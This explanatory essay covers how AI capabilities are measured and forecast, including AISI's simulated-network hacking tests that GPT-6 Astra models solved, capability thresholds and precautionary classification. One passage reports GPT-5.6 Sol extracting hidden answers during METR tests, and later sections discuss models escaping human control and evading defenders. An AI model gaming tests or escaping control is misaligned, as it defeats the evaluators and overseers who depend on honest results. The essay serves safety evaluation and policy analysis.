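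Test software can also lower a model's score. In July 2026 OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and condensed the record. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the company benefits from a high score. But a tester who used only the official software would have seen about a third of the score the model could reach.

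Successes need checking too. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers during METR's tests, it showed an ability the tests weren't meant to measure. METR believes the wording of a test's prompts can also affect how often models cheat.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which larger language models have but smaller ones lack, and which can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, developers can't foresee them by testing smaller models.

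Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and has the same independent chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A tester who marks only whole answers sees almost no ability and then a leap. A tester who marks each digit sees steady progress.

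This explains many sharp jumps well, but they can still cause harm. Someone who needs the whole answer can't use four correct digits, so for that person the ability does arrive suddenly. The reply also gives developers a way to get earlier warning, by recording partial progress as well as final success.

Forecasting has improved since then, mostly for averages. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings similarly predict overall success rates better than results on single questions. To anticipate a dangerous ability, a developer needs to predict how a model will do on one particular task.

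### The UK's cyber tests

The best public record of this problem comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. AISI's measures include an 80% time horizon, like METR's, for self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on this measure.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

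Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't measure by how much, because its tests were too easy for them. The longest exercise was 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI had set that limit low to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that results under it understate what models can do. It was unclear whether the two models began a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

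AISI also runs longer tests on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

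Opus 4.6 looks incapable when scored by its completion rate of zero, but much closer to success when scored by its average of 16 out of 32 steps. If a model is equally likely to get stuck at every step, that average implies about a 95% chance of getting through each step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. A model with that chance would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. The steps surely differ in difficulty, so the 22% is only a rough guide, but the step count did suggest that a full completion was near.

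A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, includes computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it at first. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The first result was out of date within weeks, although no new model had been released.

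### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no weak entry route deliberately planted by the designers. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had solved it. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

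| | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI has more data on AI and hacking than almost any other organization, but its forecast still failed the first time it ran the test. The success rate also went from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and a later one. That jump may be another effect of the metric, because success counts don't show how far GPT-5.6 Sol got.

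Twelve successes out of twelve put the model's success rate above about 78%, but only under the same conditions, some of which were favourable. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions use to limit help with hacking. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

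AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Even GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are inconclusive, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports.

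Sceptics reply that high scores in simulations haven't led to much harm. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI noted the argument that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch had caused no cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence about the danger of releasing GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, but weak evidence about what the model could do without them. A few months without a catastrophe is also little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

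### Deciding before the evidence is in

AI companies handle this uncertainty partly by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for hacking, High and Critical. One criterion for Critical is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

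If a developer waits until a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act too late, since the test gives only a lower bound and models keep improving between tests. It can allow for this with a *safety margin*, acting at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 40-hour tasks. It tests every three months, the length of task doubles every 4.7 months, and outsiders with better tools might get three times as much out of the model as the testers do. Task length grows by a factor of about 1.6 between tests, so the developer should act when its own tests show about

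*40 / (1.6 × 3) ≈ 8 hours*

All of these figures except the doubling time are invented. With the older doubling time of eight months, the answer would be about 10 hours, so in this example the developer's estimate of how much its tests miss matters more than the trend. That estimate is also harder to check. A margin based on either trend could have been too small for Mythos Preview.

A third method is *precautionary classification*, treating a model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't. OpenAI began planning for this after its models' scores on one kind of hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the company warned that coming models might reach the High level and said it was preparing safeguards in case they did. In February 2026, as a precaution,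 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI went further and said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified the model as Critical, and two days later it began releasing it. AISI's Zero Energy results, which support the rating according to Constantin, came out only in December. If OpenAI had waited for independent evidence of that kind before adding protections, the model would have been in use for about three months without them.

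One correct alarm doesn't show that the policy is good, because a developer who classified every model as Critical would never miss a dangerous one. Precaution also has downsides, such as denying security teams a tool that could help them find their own weak points. If extra safeguards cost $10 million in lost business and would prevent $2 billion of damage from a dangerous model, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. When the chance is this low, most precautionary classifications will look unnecessary afterwards, even if every one was sensible.

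In the same example, it matters who decides, because the developer loses the $10 million while other people would suffer most of the $2 billion of damage. If the developer would bear 1% of the damage, adding the safeguards would save it money only if the chance exceeded 50%.

### Does unevenness make a system more or less dangerous?

Morris and colleagues give arguments on both sides. On one side, they argue that a model with superhuman skill in programming or science but little awareness of context could be more dangerous than a balanced one. It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, or help someone misuse that skill. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay creature of Jewish legend, which is strong but lacks common sense.

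On the other hand, a very uneven system may be unable to carry out a complicated plan alone. Catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single skill, so a system with serious gaps would need people to fill them, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control. On this view, the main thing to watch is improvement in the system's weakest abilities, since this may mean it is becoming able to combine its strengths.

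The two arguments are mostly about different dangers, so both can be right. Suppose a plan requires five abilities, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first four but only 5% of the time at the fifth. Working alone, it completes the plan about 4% of the time. If a person supplies the fifth ability, the rate rises to 81%. The model's weakness is therefore good protection against the system acting by itself, but it does almost nothing to stop misuse by a person who can supply the missing ability.

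The protection could also disappear quickly. If the next version of the model succeeds at the fifth ability 90% of the time, its chance of completing the plan on its own rises from 4% to 73%, even though its other four abilities haven't changed. A tool that makes up for the weakness could have the same effect without a new model.

A weakness reduces the danger only if the dangerous task requires the missing ability. GPT-6 Astra passes fewer than one in twenty of Surge AI's tax assignments, but it solved Zero Energy in every run it finished. Its ability to avoid a team of defenders would matter much more, and AISI hasn't tested that. The jaggedness index can't settle the question because it counts weaknesses in tax work and in evading detection the same way.

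Morris and colleagues call for empirical research. To study misuse, researchers could give the same simulated task to people alone, a model alone, and people with the model. If the model alone usually failed but people with it did far better than people without it, the model's weak spots would be protecting against loss of control but not misuse. AISI didn't measure how much its models could help a human attacker.

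To assess the risk of losing control of a model, testers could record where each unaided run stops, supply the missing step and let the model continue. If it then finished, only that gap had kept it dependent on people. If it soon got stuck somewhere else, testers could be more confident that it would keep needing people. According to Thesis9, AISI's next version of Zero Energy will do part of this by testing separately whether models can get into the network from outside and what they can do once inside.

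For accidents, researchers could instead give the same ordinary work to agents with similar average ability but different patterns of weakness, and count the harmful mistakes. If the more uneven agents caused more harm, that would support the Golem argument. But the agents would need the same permissions, since an agent that people trust with less will do less damage, however poor its judgment.
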